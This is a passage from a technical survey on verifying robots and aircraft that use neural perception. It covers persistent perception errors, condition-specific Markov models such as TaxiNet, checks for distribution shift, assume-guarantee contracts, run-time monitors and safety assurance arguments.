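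The proof also assumes that the images are independent, but each of the 500 approaches contributed about 360 images of the same car. A 5-metre bin contains roughly 4,300 images from the 500 approaches. If images from the same approach mostly gave the same result, the correct interval would be almost three times as wide as the one calculated. The third step was not designed to compensate for this, though it may have done so in the experiment.

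### Errors that persist across images

Even perfectly accurate error rates can give the wrong answer if errors persist from one image to the next. Suppose a network misses a person in 10% of images. Consider two networks with this error rate. One makes each error independently. The other has two states, "right" and "wrong":

- after a right report, the next is wrong with probability 1/30;
- after a wrong report, the next is wrong with probability 0.7.

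In the long run, this network is also wrong 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 images, 900 follow a right report and produce 30 new errors, while 100 follow a wrong report and produce 70 more. The two networks have the same confusion matrix, but they fail very differently:

| Event | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Three images in a row are all wrong | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| At least one of ten images is wrong | 65% | 34% |

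A model that assumes independent errors can underestimate or overestimate the risk of the robot hitting the person, depending on how many misses lead to a collision. If a collision requires three misses in a row, the model underestimates the risk by a factor of 49. If a single miss is enough, it overestimates the risk, because persistent errors come in clusters with long error-free periods between them.

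Intervals don't solve this problem. With 10,000 independent images, the 95% interval for the error rate would be about 9.4% to 10.6%. Even at the upper limit, the probability of three misses in a row is only 0.12%. The model would have to include the 0.7, which no interval around 10% contains.

The engineer can solve this by making the last report part of the model's state. Each true state then needs two rows of probabilities, one for images that follow a right report and one for images that follow a wrong report. Estimating them requires recorded sequences, because testers who shuffle their images or keep only one from each approach can't tell which report came before each image. The extra rows also leave fewer images for each estimate.

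Errors often persist because their cause, such as a dark coat, glare or nightfall, is still present. If engineers can identify the cause, they can build a separate perception model for each condition.

### One perception model per condition

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson and colleagues split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. The type of error changed too. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet got both position and heading right in 964 bright images and wrongly reported "heading left" in 44. In the dark images, it got both right in 499 and reported "heading left" in 621.

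Watson and colleagues built a Markov chain for each condition and combined them into sequences of 20-step periods. For every starting state, they calculated the probability of failure during the period and the probability of ending in each of the other states. To analyse a sequence such as bright then dark, they used the states in which the aircraft ends the bright period as the starting states for the dark one.

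A small example from the paper shows how this works. A system has two working states. From state 1, it ends a period in state 1 with probability 0.6, in state 2 with probability 0.2, and fails with probability 0.2. From state 2, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If it starts in state 1, the probability that it fails within two periods is

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The table gives the failure probabilities for TaxiNet. The starting position is uncertain, so each figure is the worst case over a range of possibilities. A nominal start means the aircraft is on the centre line and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 0.9. The remaining probability may fall on any other combination of position and heading.

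| Two periods | Nominal start | Start near the centre | Start far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled images | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The last row uses a single perception model for all the images. Its nominal figure of 0.307 is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and far too low for one that taxis only in the dark. The pooled model in effect redraws the lighting at random at every step, although real lighting barely changes between two images. An airport that restricted the system to daylight would get the lower figure of 0.030, but it could not learn this from the pooled analysis alone.

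The order of the periods also matters. For a nominal start, darkness followed by light is worse than light followed by darkness, probably because an aircraft that starts badly can return to the centre line during a bright period before the dark one begins.

Reusing the results for each period saves time. Preparing the bright and dark models took about 80 seconds, and Watson and colleagues could then combine them into any sequence almost immediately. PRISM took about 480 seconds to analyse one sequence of 64 bright periods directly.

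### A bound for conditions in any order

An airport can't know in advance when clouds will darken the taxiway. Watson and colleagues therefore also calculate a bound that holds for any order of conditions. If the probability of failure in each period is at most e, whatever happened earlier, then the probability of surviving k periods is at least (1 − e)^k. The probability of failure is therefore at most

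1 − (1 − e)^k.

Showing that e applies to every period is difficult because the vehicle may survive one period but end it in a bad position. The proof needs an *invariant*, a condition on the starting probabilities. Whenever the condition holds at the start of a period, the probability of failure in that period must be at most e, and if the vehicle survives, the condition must hold again at the start of the next period.

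In the two-state example, suppose the invariant is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst starting distribution is 0.7 for state 1 and 0.3 for state 2, which gives a failure probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. (The paper gives 0.15, which is too low for this start.) After a period without failure, the probability of state 1 is between 0.37 and 0.58, so the invariant still holds. The probability of failure within three periods is therefore at most 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%, and the exact figure for the worst start is 41%.

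The formula is not valid under every condition. For example, if the system starts in state 1 with probability at most 0.4, the failure probability in the first period is at most 0.14. But the probability of state 1 can then rise to 0.42 among the surviving runs, so the failure probability in the next period may exceed 0.14.

Watson and colleagues find invariants by trial and error. They choose a value e and propose the condition that the failure probability in the next period is at most e, whichever type of period comes next. An automatic solver checks whether, whenever this condition holds, it still holds after a period without failure. If it doesn't, they try a higher e.

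For TaxiNet in bright light only, this works with e = 0.01, so ten bright periods have a failure probability of at most 9.6%. For bright and dark periods in any order, e = 0.306 gives a bound of 52% for two periods and 84% for five. The 0.551 for two dark periods does not contradict the 52% bound, because the two figures cover different starts, and the nominal range includes some starts that do not satisfy the invariant.

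Watson and colleagues' other example is a simulated model racing car that uses a laser scanner, and its conditions are types of track segment. From a nominal start, the car fails with probability 0.069 on four right turns and 0.338 on four left turns, and never on four straight segments. For all three types in any order, they report an e of 0.74, which is too high to be useful. Without left turns, e drops to 0.13, but the bound for four segments is still 43%. A designer can learn from these results that the left turns need work, but not how often a real car would crash. They advise treating the high error probabilities with caution because the models are simplified.

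The method requires a list of conditions and a labelled data set for each. The guarantee does not cover any condition missing from the list, such as snow. The method also treats conditions as constant within a period, so it has to model a gradual sunset as a sudden change from bright to dark.

### Checking whether a new environment fits

A robot may also move to a building that its engineers have never seen. The images there may differ from those in its tests, which is a *distribution shift*. Peper and colleagues check whether an existing interval model is still valid in the new environment. Their guarantee has three parts:

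- With confidence 1 − α, the interval model includes the true probabilities in the original environment.
- If it does, a run is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β.
- Given data from a new environment, there is a probability of 1 − γ that the true probabilities there also lie within the model's intervals.

The first two parts give a guarantee for the original environment. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, for example, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 90% of runs are safe. For a new environment, γ replaces α. If the probability that the model fits is 0.75, and at least 90% of runs are safe when it does, the overall probability of a safe run is at least 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%.

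The third part is Bayesian. Peper and colleagues start from a uniform prior, update it with labelled images from the new environment and calculate how much of the posterior lies within the model's intervals. Suppose the original model allows a rate of false "open" reports between 1% and 5%. The results for several possible tests in a new building are:

| False reports in the new building | Probability that the rate is within 1–5% |
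|---|---|
| 3 of 100 | 73% |
| 30 of 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 12 of 100 | 0.2% |
| 0 of 1,000 | almost 0 |

The first two rows have the same observed error rate, but 100 images are too few to show clearly that the model fits. In the last row, the network almost certainly performs better than the model allows. A poor fit therefore means that the old proof no longer applies, not that the robot is unsafe.

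Choosing α involves a trade-off. Wider intervals are more likely to include the true probabilities, in both the old environment and a new one. But they also allow for worse behaviour, which lowers the probability of a safe run that the model checker can guarantee.

### Results in two simulated tasks

In Peper and colleagues' first task, a simulated robot must come within 2 units of a target in 100 steps without hitting either of two barriers. It knows its own position, but its estimates of the target's position contain random errors. The researchers divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69 from the usual start and 0.84 from the closest of the ten starting points they checked.

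The real success rate was much higher than guaranteed, with the robot succeeding in all 1,000 runs of each of four tests in the original environment. The guarantee is so cautious because the model allows many movements that the robot never makes. About four in five of the model's transitions did not occur in the real system. Tile size also strongly affects the guarantee. In a separate comparison, the guaranteed probability was 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide and 0.695 with tiles 0.75 units wide.

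Peper and colleagues then shifted the robot's estimates of the target by a fixed amount. The table shows the four unshifted tests and three of the ten shifted ones.

| Shift | Observed success rate | Probability that the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| None (four tests) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 units | 50.5% | 0.0000 |
| 2.60 units | 26.3% | 0.0000 |
| 3.00 units | 2.5% | 0.0000 |

The check clearly separates the two groups, but these are easy cases. A shift of 2.45 units moves the average estimate outside the 2-unit circle that the robot has to reach. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether the model still covered them. An engineer would most need the check for these smaller shifts, since a large drop in the success rate would be obvious without it.

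The second task was *mountain car*, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car must swing back and forth between two hills to gain speed. A network estimates the car's position from noisy images. The interval model, with 1,008 tiles, guarantees that the car reaches the top within 200 steps with a probability of at least 0.9991 from two starting states. But in both states the car is already close to the top and moving towards it at or near its maximum speed, so it needs only a few more steps. The usual start, near the bottom of the valley, is much harder. The new data for this task had the same level of image noise as the original, so the experiment tested whether the model fits an unchanged environment, not whether the check detects a shift.

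Each figure for how well the model fits is the median over all the tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median rather than the lowest value because a few tiles with little data would make the lowest value misleadingly low. The median is a useful warning signal, but it can't serve as the 1 − γ in the guarantee, because up to half of the tiles can fit worse than the median and the robot may cross those tiles on every run. The guarantee also requires all the tiles to fit at once. If each of the 576 tiles fitted independently with probability 0.75, the probability that all of them did would be about 1 in 10⁷².

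The original model's confidence level has a similar weakness. Cleaveland and colleagues divide the permitted error by the number of bins, so their confidence level applies to the whole model. Peper and colleagues' algorithm divides it by the number of possible estimates within a tile, but not by the number of tiles. With α = 0.05, up to 29 of the 576 tiles, on average, could have an interval that misses the true probability. The algorithm also calculates intervals only for estimates that occurred at least once in a tile. With 200 estimates per tile, an error that never occurred could still have a true rate of 1.5%.

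For the delivery robot, an engineer could apply the check to each situation separately, starting with those that contribute most to the collision probability, such as a closed glass door at the end of a corridor. Peper and colleagues suggest a similar focus for future work. Someone still has to record the true state of every door in the new building, so the check has to take place before the robot starts work there. It can't detect later changes, such as a new lamp that shines into the camera.

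## Contracts between learned components and the decision-maker

The TaxiNet and DeepDECS models put perception, the decision-maker and the physics into one calculation, which needs a probability for every perception error in every situation. The alternative is to analyse the parts separately and join the results with *contracts*. A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. For the delivery robot's decision-maker, the assumption could be that the door is open whenever perception reports "open", and the guarantee could be that the robot never sets off through a closed door. Model checking can prove that the guarantee follows from the assumption, and testing must then measure how often the assumption fails.

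### Joining a proof to a test result

Call the assumption A. AJPF can prove that the repaired doorway agent crosses only if it believes that the door is open, and A supplies the missing link from belief to fact. If A holds throughout a mission, the robot never sets off through a closed door. Any mission in which it does so must therefore be one in which A failed at some point. Hence

P(safety fails during a mission) ≤ P(A fails during a mission) ≤ p,

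where the upper bound p comes from tests. Suppose A holds in all of 300 independent test missions. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then 1%, so the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the robot sets off through a closed door in at most 1% of missions. The proof covers every possible mission and adds no statistical error, so the confidence level stays the same.

If A has two parts, their bounds add. Suppose one set of tests shows that false reports of "open" occur in at most 0.5% of missions, and another shows that the robot loses track of its position in at most 0.3%, each with 97.5% confidence. The combined bound is 0.8% with 95% confidence, even if the two failures tend to occur together.

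The inequality gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. A false report of "open" while the robot is waiting for a person to pass breaks A but does no harm, so the true rate may be far below p.

### Why a bound per image often fails

Most teams have error rates per image, not per mission. Suppose A fails on one image in 10,000, and the robot processes 10 images a second for an hour. That makes 36,000 images, and adding up their failure probabilities gives

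36,000 × 0.0001 = 3.6.

A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. A more careful calculation, assuming independent errors, still gives about a 97% chance that a mission contains at least one failure of A. To get the bound down to 1%, A's failure rate would have to be one in 3.6 million images. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes almost 11 million independent images without a failure.

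The engineer can instead weaken the assumption. If the decision-maker sets off only after three reports of "open" in a row, it needs to assume only that perception never makes three consecutive errors. With independent errors, the bound becomes

36,000 × 0.0001³ = 3.6 in 100 million.

This figure holds only if errors are independent. Suppose the error rate is still one in 10,000, but each error has a 70% chance of being followed by another. An average mission then contains about 1.1 runs of errors, and about half of these (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) last for at least three images. The new assumption would fail in about 41% of missions.

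Counting each mission as one trial avoids the problem, but 300 one-hour missions take 300 hours, and someone has to check the true state of every door.

*Conformal prediction* also treats a whole run as one trial, but it bounds the size of the perception error. Suppose a tester records 99 runs and notes the largest error in each. There is at least a 95% probability that the largest error in another run of the same kind will be no greater than the 95th smallest of these values. The tester must then prove that the robot is safe for all errors up to that size. The 95% is an average over possible sets of recorded runs, so the claim differs slightly from a bound with a stated confidence level.

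Bounding each step separately takes far more data than bounding the whole run. For 100 steps and the same overall 95%, each step needs a level of 99.95%, which takes at least 1,999 recorded runs instead of 19. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* explains that per-step bounds become too loose for practical use as runs get longer. A single limit for all situations can also be too loose, for example if images blur only at high speed. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate separate limits for different regions of the state space. On the mountain car task, this gave tighter safety guarantees than limits that vary only with time.

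### Generating the assumption automatically

A useful assumption must be strong enough for the safety proof and weak enough to hold in practice. An early proposal, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), started from properties that tools could prove about the network. Mitra and colleagues point out that a contract found this way is certain to hold but may not be enough to make the system safe.

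Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, start from the safety requirement instead. They remove TaxiNet and the camera from the model of the taxiing aircraft and let perception report anything at all. Their algorithm then calculates which sequences of reports are harmless:

1. It combines the controller, the aircraft's movements and the safety requirement into one model, in which every violation leads to an error state.
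2. It works backwards from the error state and marks every situation from which no later report could prevent the violation.
3. It hides the aircraft's true state, so that only the reports remain visible. If a sequence of reports could lead to an error, it counts as unsafe.
4. It removes the unsafe sequences. The rest form the *weakest assumption*, which rules out only sequences that could cause a violation.

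Before this, the team checks the controller with perfect perception, so that any faults of its own come to light first.

With three position classes and three headings, the generated assumption has seven states. The controller's response to each report is known, so the assumption can be written as the commands that a report may trigger:

| State of the aircraft | Safe commands |
|---|---|
| Centred, straight | Any |
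| Centred, heading left | Turn right, go straight |
| Centred, heading right | Turn left, go straight |
| Left, straight | Turn right, go straight |
| Right, straight | Turn left, go straight |
| Left, heading left | Turn right |
| Right, heading right | Turn left |

For example, when the aircraft is right of the line and points right, only three of the nine possible reports are safe: "centred, heading right", "right, straight" and "right, heading right". The first two are wrong but still make the controller turn left. A tester can check the network against this rule using single labelled images. The rule is more lenient than requiring the correct answer. If the network follows all such rules, the aircraft is safe.

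According to the published error rates, TaxiNet gives a wrong report for 35% of images in which the aircraft is centred and straight, but no single report can cause a violation from that position. When the aircraft is on the right and points right, TaxiNet breaks the rule for about 26% of images. The probability that it breaks the assumption within two reports, starting from the centre line, is therefore about 8%. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that this probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

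The method scaled well to finer position classes. With 101 classes, the assumption had 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model of the controller and aircraft, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

Other tools allow the assumption to fail occasionally. Mitra and colleagues describe Pacti, a program for calculating with contracts. Pacti takes a contract for the controller and a minimum probability that the whole system meets its requirement, and calculates a contract for perception, expressed as a confusion matrix. Developers can then compare this matrix with the measured one.

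### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* states, for each true state, which estimates are acceptable. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) gives two conditions the contract must meet. *Conformance* means that the component's estimates always lie within the acceptable set, and *correctness* means that the system stays safe with any estimate from that set. Engineers prove correctness with the usual verification methods but can check conformance only on data.

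Suppose the delivery robot drives towards a closed glass door at 1 metre per second and needs 1 metre to stop. It estimates the distance ten times a second and brakes to a halt once an estimate is below 1.5 metres. At least one estimate comes while the robot is between 1.1 and 1 metre from the door. The contract therefore only needs to require that every estimate in this range is below 1.5 metres. An estimate of 10 metres at a true distance of 3 metres is acceptable, even though it would violate a fixed error limit of 0.4 metres. An estimate that is too short is also safe, but it may leave the robot standing in the corridor, so a separate requirement has to ensure that the robot makes progress.

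This contract resembles the rules that Păsăreanu and colleagues generate for single images. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) makes the same comparison and notes that perception contracts use continuous states, while related work on generated assumptions uses discrete, probabilistic models.

A contract may hold only in some conditions. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows it until a contract meets both requirements. Researchers used it to find the daylight levels and sun angles under which an automatic landing system is safe. Because they check conformance on data, the result still needs a statistical bound before it can support a claim about missions.

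### ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines tests and proofs and tracks the resulting probability. The user divides the system into components and writes a contract for each, with temporal formulas for its assumption and guarantee. A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. A program written in Scenic provides the surroundings by drawing random scenes for a simulator.

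The tool accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

- simulated runs, from which it calculates a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound;
- a proof that the program Lean 4 has checked, which counts as a probability of 1;
- an assumption by the user, with a stated probability and confidence, for example from a manufacturer's specification.

If two components satisfy their contracts with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, the tool gives the combination a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. It multiplies the two confidence levels, which assumes that the evidence for one component is independent of the evidence for the other. Adding the permitted errors (one minus each confidence level) would avoid this assumption and lower the combined confidence only slightly. For two results at 99.9% confidence, both methods give about 99.8%.

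The main case study is an emergency brake for a simulated car. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance to the car in front, and the system uses the median. The manufacturers are supposed to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 metres for the radar if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and for the laser if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The median is within 0.1 metres of the truth whenever two of the three estimates are. The perception contract therefore holds without tests in the 35% of scenes that meet both conditions, and all the simulation time can go to the other 65%.

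Lean proofs show that the controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too short, and that the component contracts together imply that the car stays more than 5 metres from the one in front. The user assumes a 99% probability that the brakes work as specified. Perception reached 95.59%, so the result for the car is 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%.

In a second study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind, using satellite navigation and a camera-based position estimate. Both sensors and the motors are within their specified conditions in 53% of scenes. The table shows the results after eight hours of simulation, excluding rejected scenes.

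| Case | Simulated runs | Runs passed by proof | Failures | Lower bound on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, without sensor guarantees | 3,594 | 0 | 220 | 91.55% |
| Brake, with sensor guarantees | 3,643 | 1,876 | 197 | 94.59% |
| Drone, without sensor guarantees | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, with sensor guarantees | 1,738 | 1,980 | 0 | 99.81% |

The confidence level is 99.8% for the brake and 99.9% for the drone. Vin and colleagues report that the brake analysis with sensor guarantees gave a better bound after 15 minutes than the other analysis did after eight hours.

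The brake comparison is weaker than it looks. Vin and colleagues' published assurance case shows that the runs in the first row tested only perception, although they describe the row as testing the whole system. The tool combined the result with the same proofs and the same assumption about the brakes. The 220 failures are therefore distance errors, many of which may have been harmless. If 3,594 runs of the whole car had produced no dangerous approach, ordinary testing would have given a bound of 99.8%.

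The two brake results are also inconsistent. Both should estimate the same failure rate, but 3.6% of all counted runs failed with the guarantees and 6.1% failed without them, a difference too large to be chance. Either the simulated sensors violated their guarantees or the two sets of runs differed in some other way. At a failure rate of 3.6%, the analysis without guarantees would have reached about 94.4%, so most of the improvement seems to come from this discrepancy.

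The drone study is better evidence for the method because its baseline did test the whole drone. The guarantees roughly halved the bound on failures, from 0.39% to 0.19%, because the proof covered about half of the scenes. This gain depends on the analysis's assumption that the two sensors always meet their specifications. If each did so in only 99.9% of flights, about half of the gain would disappear.

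The proofs for the brake took a long time to write by hand, but the AI programming tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Using AI here adds little risk because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks every proof. The models have larger limitations. The simulated sensors, including the camera, add an error to the true value, so the studies did not test a real vision network. Vin and colleagues also leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

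### Monitoring the assumption

A *run-time monitor* checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds. The 2018 proposal recommended such checks, with a fail-safe action for inputs outside the contract. But a perception contract compares the estimate with the true state, which the robot does not know, so a monitor cannot check it directly. Four kinds of monitor avoid this problem in different ways.

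**Sequences of reports.** The seven-state assumption for the aircraft refers only to reports, so a monitoring program can follow it during operation. The program calculates where the aircraft must be from its starting position and every command since then. This calculation is exact in the model, but on a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface could move the aircraft in ways the calculation doesn't include.

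**Possible true states.** Miao and colleagues reverse the perception contract to obtain all the true states that could have produced an estimate. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these were the true one. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had been unsafe, this method prevented the violation in 33, and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average. A neural network had learned the reversed contract from data, and they attribute the 12 remaining failures to the contract sometimes leaving out the true state. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) used a similar method to land a real quadcopter safely, while a controller without it failed.

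**Operating conditions.** Mitra and colleagues describe monitors that predict whether the robot is leaving the conditions it was designed for, using only variables the robot can measure.

**Doubtful images.** The TaxiNet guard rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong.

An alarm is useful only if the decision-maker responds safely. The decision-maker needs a fallback plan, such as stopping, that does not rely on the suspect component. Model checking can prove that the decision-maker always selects this plan after an alarm, for example by checking G (alarm → X ¬crossing). The alarm must also come early enough. The aircraft's monitor reacts to the same report that would trigger the dangerous command, so the system must block that command. Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed with PRISM that the monitored aircraft never breaks its safety requirements, but their model ends at the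 alarm, so the result assumes that the aircraft is safe after it aborts.

With a monitor, a mission can become unsafe in two ways: A fails without a timely alarm, or an alarm occurs and the fallback fails. The bound is

P(safety fails) ≤ p × m + a × f,

where m is the share of A's failures that the monitor misses or reports too late, a is the probability of any alarm during a mission, and f is the probability that the fallback fails after an alarm. Suppose A fails in 2% of missions, the monitor misses 10% of these failures, and false alarms occur in another 5% of missions. Then a is 1.8% + 5% = 6.8%. If stopping fails 1% of the time, the bound is 0.2% + 0.07% = 0.27%, compared with 2% without the monitor. But if the robot is crossing a road and stopping there is dangerous 30% of the time, the bound is 2.2%, which is worse than having no monitor.

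False alarms also add up over a mission. A monitor that raises a false alarm on one image in 10,000 would stop the robot 3.6 times an hour. The missed share m is hard to measure because A seldom fails. Even if the monitor detects all of 30 recorded failures, the 95% upper bound on m is 9.5%. This bound is another statistical claim, so its permitted error counts towards the total. The recorded failures must also resemble those that occur in use, since a monitor that relies on the same camera may miss a mirrored door for the same reason the network does.

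### Choosing between a contract and a joint model

| | Contract | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about perception | A bound on how often A fails during a mission | Error probabilities for every state, and for sequences if errors persist |
| Evidence about the rest | A proof that the system is safe while A holds | A model of the decision-maker and the physics |
| Useless answer | A fails in most missions, or is too weak for the proof | The error probabilities are unknown or their intervals too wide |

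A joint model suits a system that makes frequent errors and usually recovers from them. TaxiNet is wrong so often that a contract requiring correct reports would fail almost at once, but a joint model can be used to calculate how often the errors combine to cause a violation. The weakest assumption avoids this problem in principle, because in the aircraft model it fails exactly when the next command would break a safety requirement. But calculating how often it fails requires either many whole runs or a joint model, and Păsăreanu and colleagues used a joint model.

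Contracts suit rare errors with unknown patterns, because a bound from whole missions doesn't require a model of how errors cluster. With a contract, developers who retrain the network have to repeat the tests but not the proof. If they change the decision-maker, they need a new proof and usually new tests too, because the robot may approach doors from different angles and so see different images.

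If the robot moves to another building, the proof still holds, but the bound on A may not. Peper and colleagues identify this as a gap in earlier work with contracts, and one way to address it is their check of whether an interval model fits a new environment. A contract would be reasonable for the delivery robot's handling of closed glass doors, because one false report of "open" can cause a collision. A joint model is likely to give a more useful answer for steering along the corridor, because each error shifts the robot by a few centimetres and the next image allows a correction.

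## Building one assurance argument from tests and proofs

A contract or a joint model bounds one kind of failure, but someone still has to decide whether the delivery robot may work in a particular building. To support that decision, engineers write an *assurance argument*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### An argument for the delivery robot

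Suppose the robot makes 20 delivery missions a day, and the building's owner accepts at most one collision with a closed door per 10,000 missions. Showing by direct testing that the robot meets this limit would take about 30,000 missions without a collision, or more than four years. The engineers can instead analyse the steps that lead to a collision. The robot must set off towards a closed door, and the laser scanner that stops it when something is too close must fail.

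| Goal | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot hits a closed door in at most 1 of 10,000 missions | Goals 2 to 6 |
| 2 | The decision-maker issues "cross" only if it believes that the door is open | Proof by AJPF |
| 3 | Perception reports a closed door as open in at most 1 of 100 missions | 370 missions without a false report |
| 4 | If the robot sets off towards a closed door, the scanner fails to stop it at most 1 time in 100 | 370 staged approaches, all stopped in time |
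| 5 | The installed program runs as the proof assumes | Version records and timing logs |
| 6 | The robot stops and calls a person if it leaves the tested conditions | Tests of the run-time monitor |

Engineers often draw such an argument in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). A rectangle holds a goal, a claim that needs support. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how smaller goals support a larger one. Circles at the bottom hold solutions, which are references to evidence. Rounded boxes at the side give context, such as the building and the robot's top speed, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. A diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished, so a reviewer can find the gaps quickly.

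The combined failure probability has to be calculated separately from the diagram. The proof and the perception tests together show, by the reasoning used for contracts, that the robot sets off towards a closed door in at most 1% of missions. The scanner fails in at most 1% of those cases, so both failures occur in at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of missions, or one in 10,000. Each set of 370 trials gives 97.5% confidence in its bound, so both bounds hold with at least 95% confidence.

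The multiplication is valid only if the scanner works equally well in missions where the camera is wrong. Suppose glass doors cause most of the false reports, and the laser beam passes through the glass half the time. The robot would then collide in up to 0.5% of missions, 50 times the target. Staged approaches to wooden doors would not reveal this. The engineers have to state the assumption in an oval or, better, repeat the approaches at the doors the camera misjudged.

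The goal about the installed program also matters because the proof for the doorway agent assumes that the belief "open" cannot disappear after the agent chooses a plan and before it commands the robot to cross. The engineers can lock the agent's beliefs during that interval and use timing logs to confirm that the lock works.

Monitoring covers conditions that the tests left out. For example, the robot stops if the corridor becomes darker than in any test. The log also provides a running check on the perception figure. In 1,000 missions, a false-report rate of 1% would cause about ten emergency stops in front of closed doors. If the log shows 20, the true rate is almost certainly above 1%, since a 1% rate would produce 20 or more stops only about 0.3% of the time.

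### Where the target for perception comes from

The 1% for perception follows from the target for the whole robot. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe how to derive such figures systematically in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. (Some of these researchers also built the Markov chain of danger levels for a wheeled robot.) Their main example is a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and other equipment, using a YOLOv3 network to recognise six kinds of object.

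The analysis begins with a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), in which a group of experts applies a list of guide words to each connection between components. For the connection from the object detector to the path planner, the guide words include "wrong value", "no value" and "too late". A wrong value can come from a misclassified object and lead to a collision with the equipment. The guide words prompt the experts to consider failures that nobody has seen yet. For the delivery robot, "too late" would prompt them to consider the door closing after the camera has taken its picture, a case the argument above leaves out.

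The team then arrange causes and consequences into a *fault tree*, with the accident at the top, component failures at the bottom, and logic gates connecting them. An AND gate requires all the failures below it to occur, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An OR gate requires only one, so adding their probabilities gives an upper bound. Engineers can calculate upwards from known failure rates, or start with a target at the top and divide it among the components. In the underwater example, one path runs from a misclassified object through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance.

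Someone still has to choose the number at the top. Dong and colleagues list four principles that regulators use:

- In Britain, operators must reduce risk until any further reduction would take unreasonable cost or effort.
- French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
- The US Food and Drug Administration requires a new medical device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
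- Under the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, a new system must not significantly add to the risk of death in the group with the lowest natural death rate.

For the underwater robot, the proposed benchmark is how often human divers and operators of remote-controlled vehicles cause accidents. There was too little data on this to set a numerical target, so the example demonstrates the method without producing a required figure for the network. A delivery robot has the same difficulty, since few offices record how often people push trolleys into doors.

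Their argument uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which is structured much like GSN. It requires a "side-claim" wherever the reasoning could fail. For example, the team replace "the robot is acceptably safe" with "the robot meets all its safety requirements". The side-claim is that these requirements are well defined, cover every source of risk and match accepted levels of risk. It is needed because a robot could meet every requirement on an incomplete list and still be dangerous.

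### Evidence about the learned component

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), published in 2021, helps teams to build the part of the argument that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, which for the door detector could look like this:

1. *Safety assurance scoping.* The team describes the robot, the building and the detector's role, and adopts the requirement from the analysis of the whole robot: a false "open" in at most one mission out of 100.
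2. *Safety requirements.* The team translates this into requirements on the network's accuracy and robustness, such as no three false reports in a row in any light from dusk to full sun.
3. *Data management.* The team specifies which images it needs, checks that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keeps separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. *Model learning.* The developers train the network, record why they chose its design, and test it internally.
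5. *Model verification.* The team checks the finished network against the requirements, using the separate verification images.
6. *Model deployment.* The team tests the detector inside the complete robot and plans how to handle wrong outputs and unfamiliar inputs.

Each stage has a template in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and a team that cannot complete the template returns to an earlier stage. The guidance does not specify a required failure rate, because that depends on the robot.

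Dong and colleagues propose a method for calculating a failure rate for the verification stage. The day-and-night example weights error rates by how often each situation occurs in use. Their method does the same, but with cells of images instead of situations, each so small that all its images should have the same correct label. It finds each cell's error rate by testing many slightly altered images. Real images have too many possible cells to test them all, so the team use another network to compress each image to a few numbers, eight in the underwater example. They estimate the weights from these numbers and test only a sample of cells.

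For a small artificial problem with 62,500 cells, the method gives an error rate of 0.49%. An unweighted average over the cells gives only 0.30%, because inputs are more common near the boundary between the two classes, where most errors occur. The published 97.5% upper bound is barely higher than 0.49%, but it appears to contain a mistake. It matches the formula only if the column labelled "variance" lists the standard deviation. If the column does list the variance, the bound would be about 0.88%.

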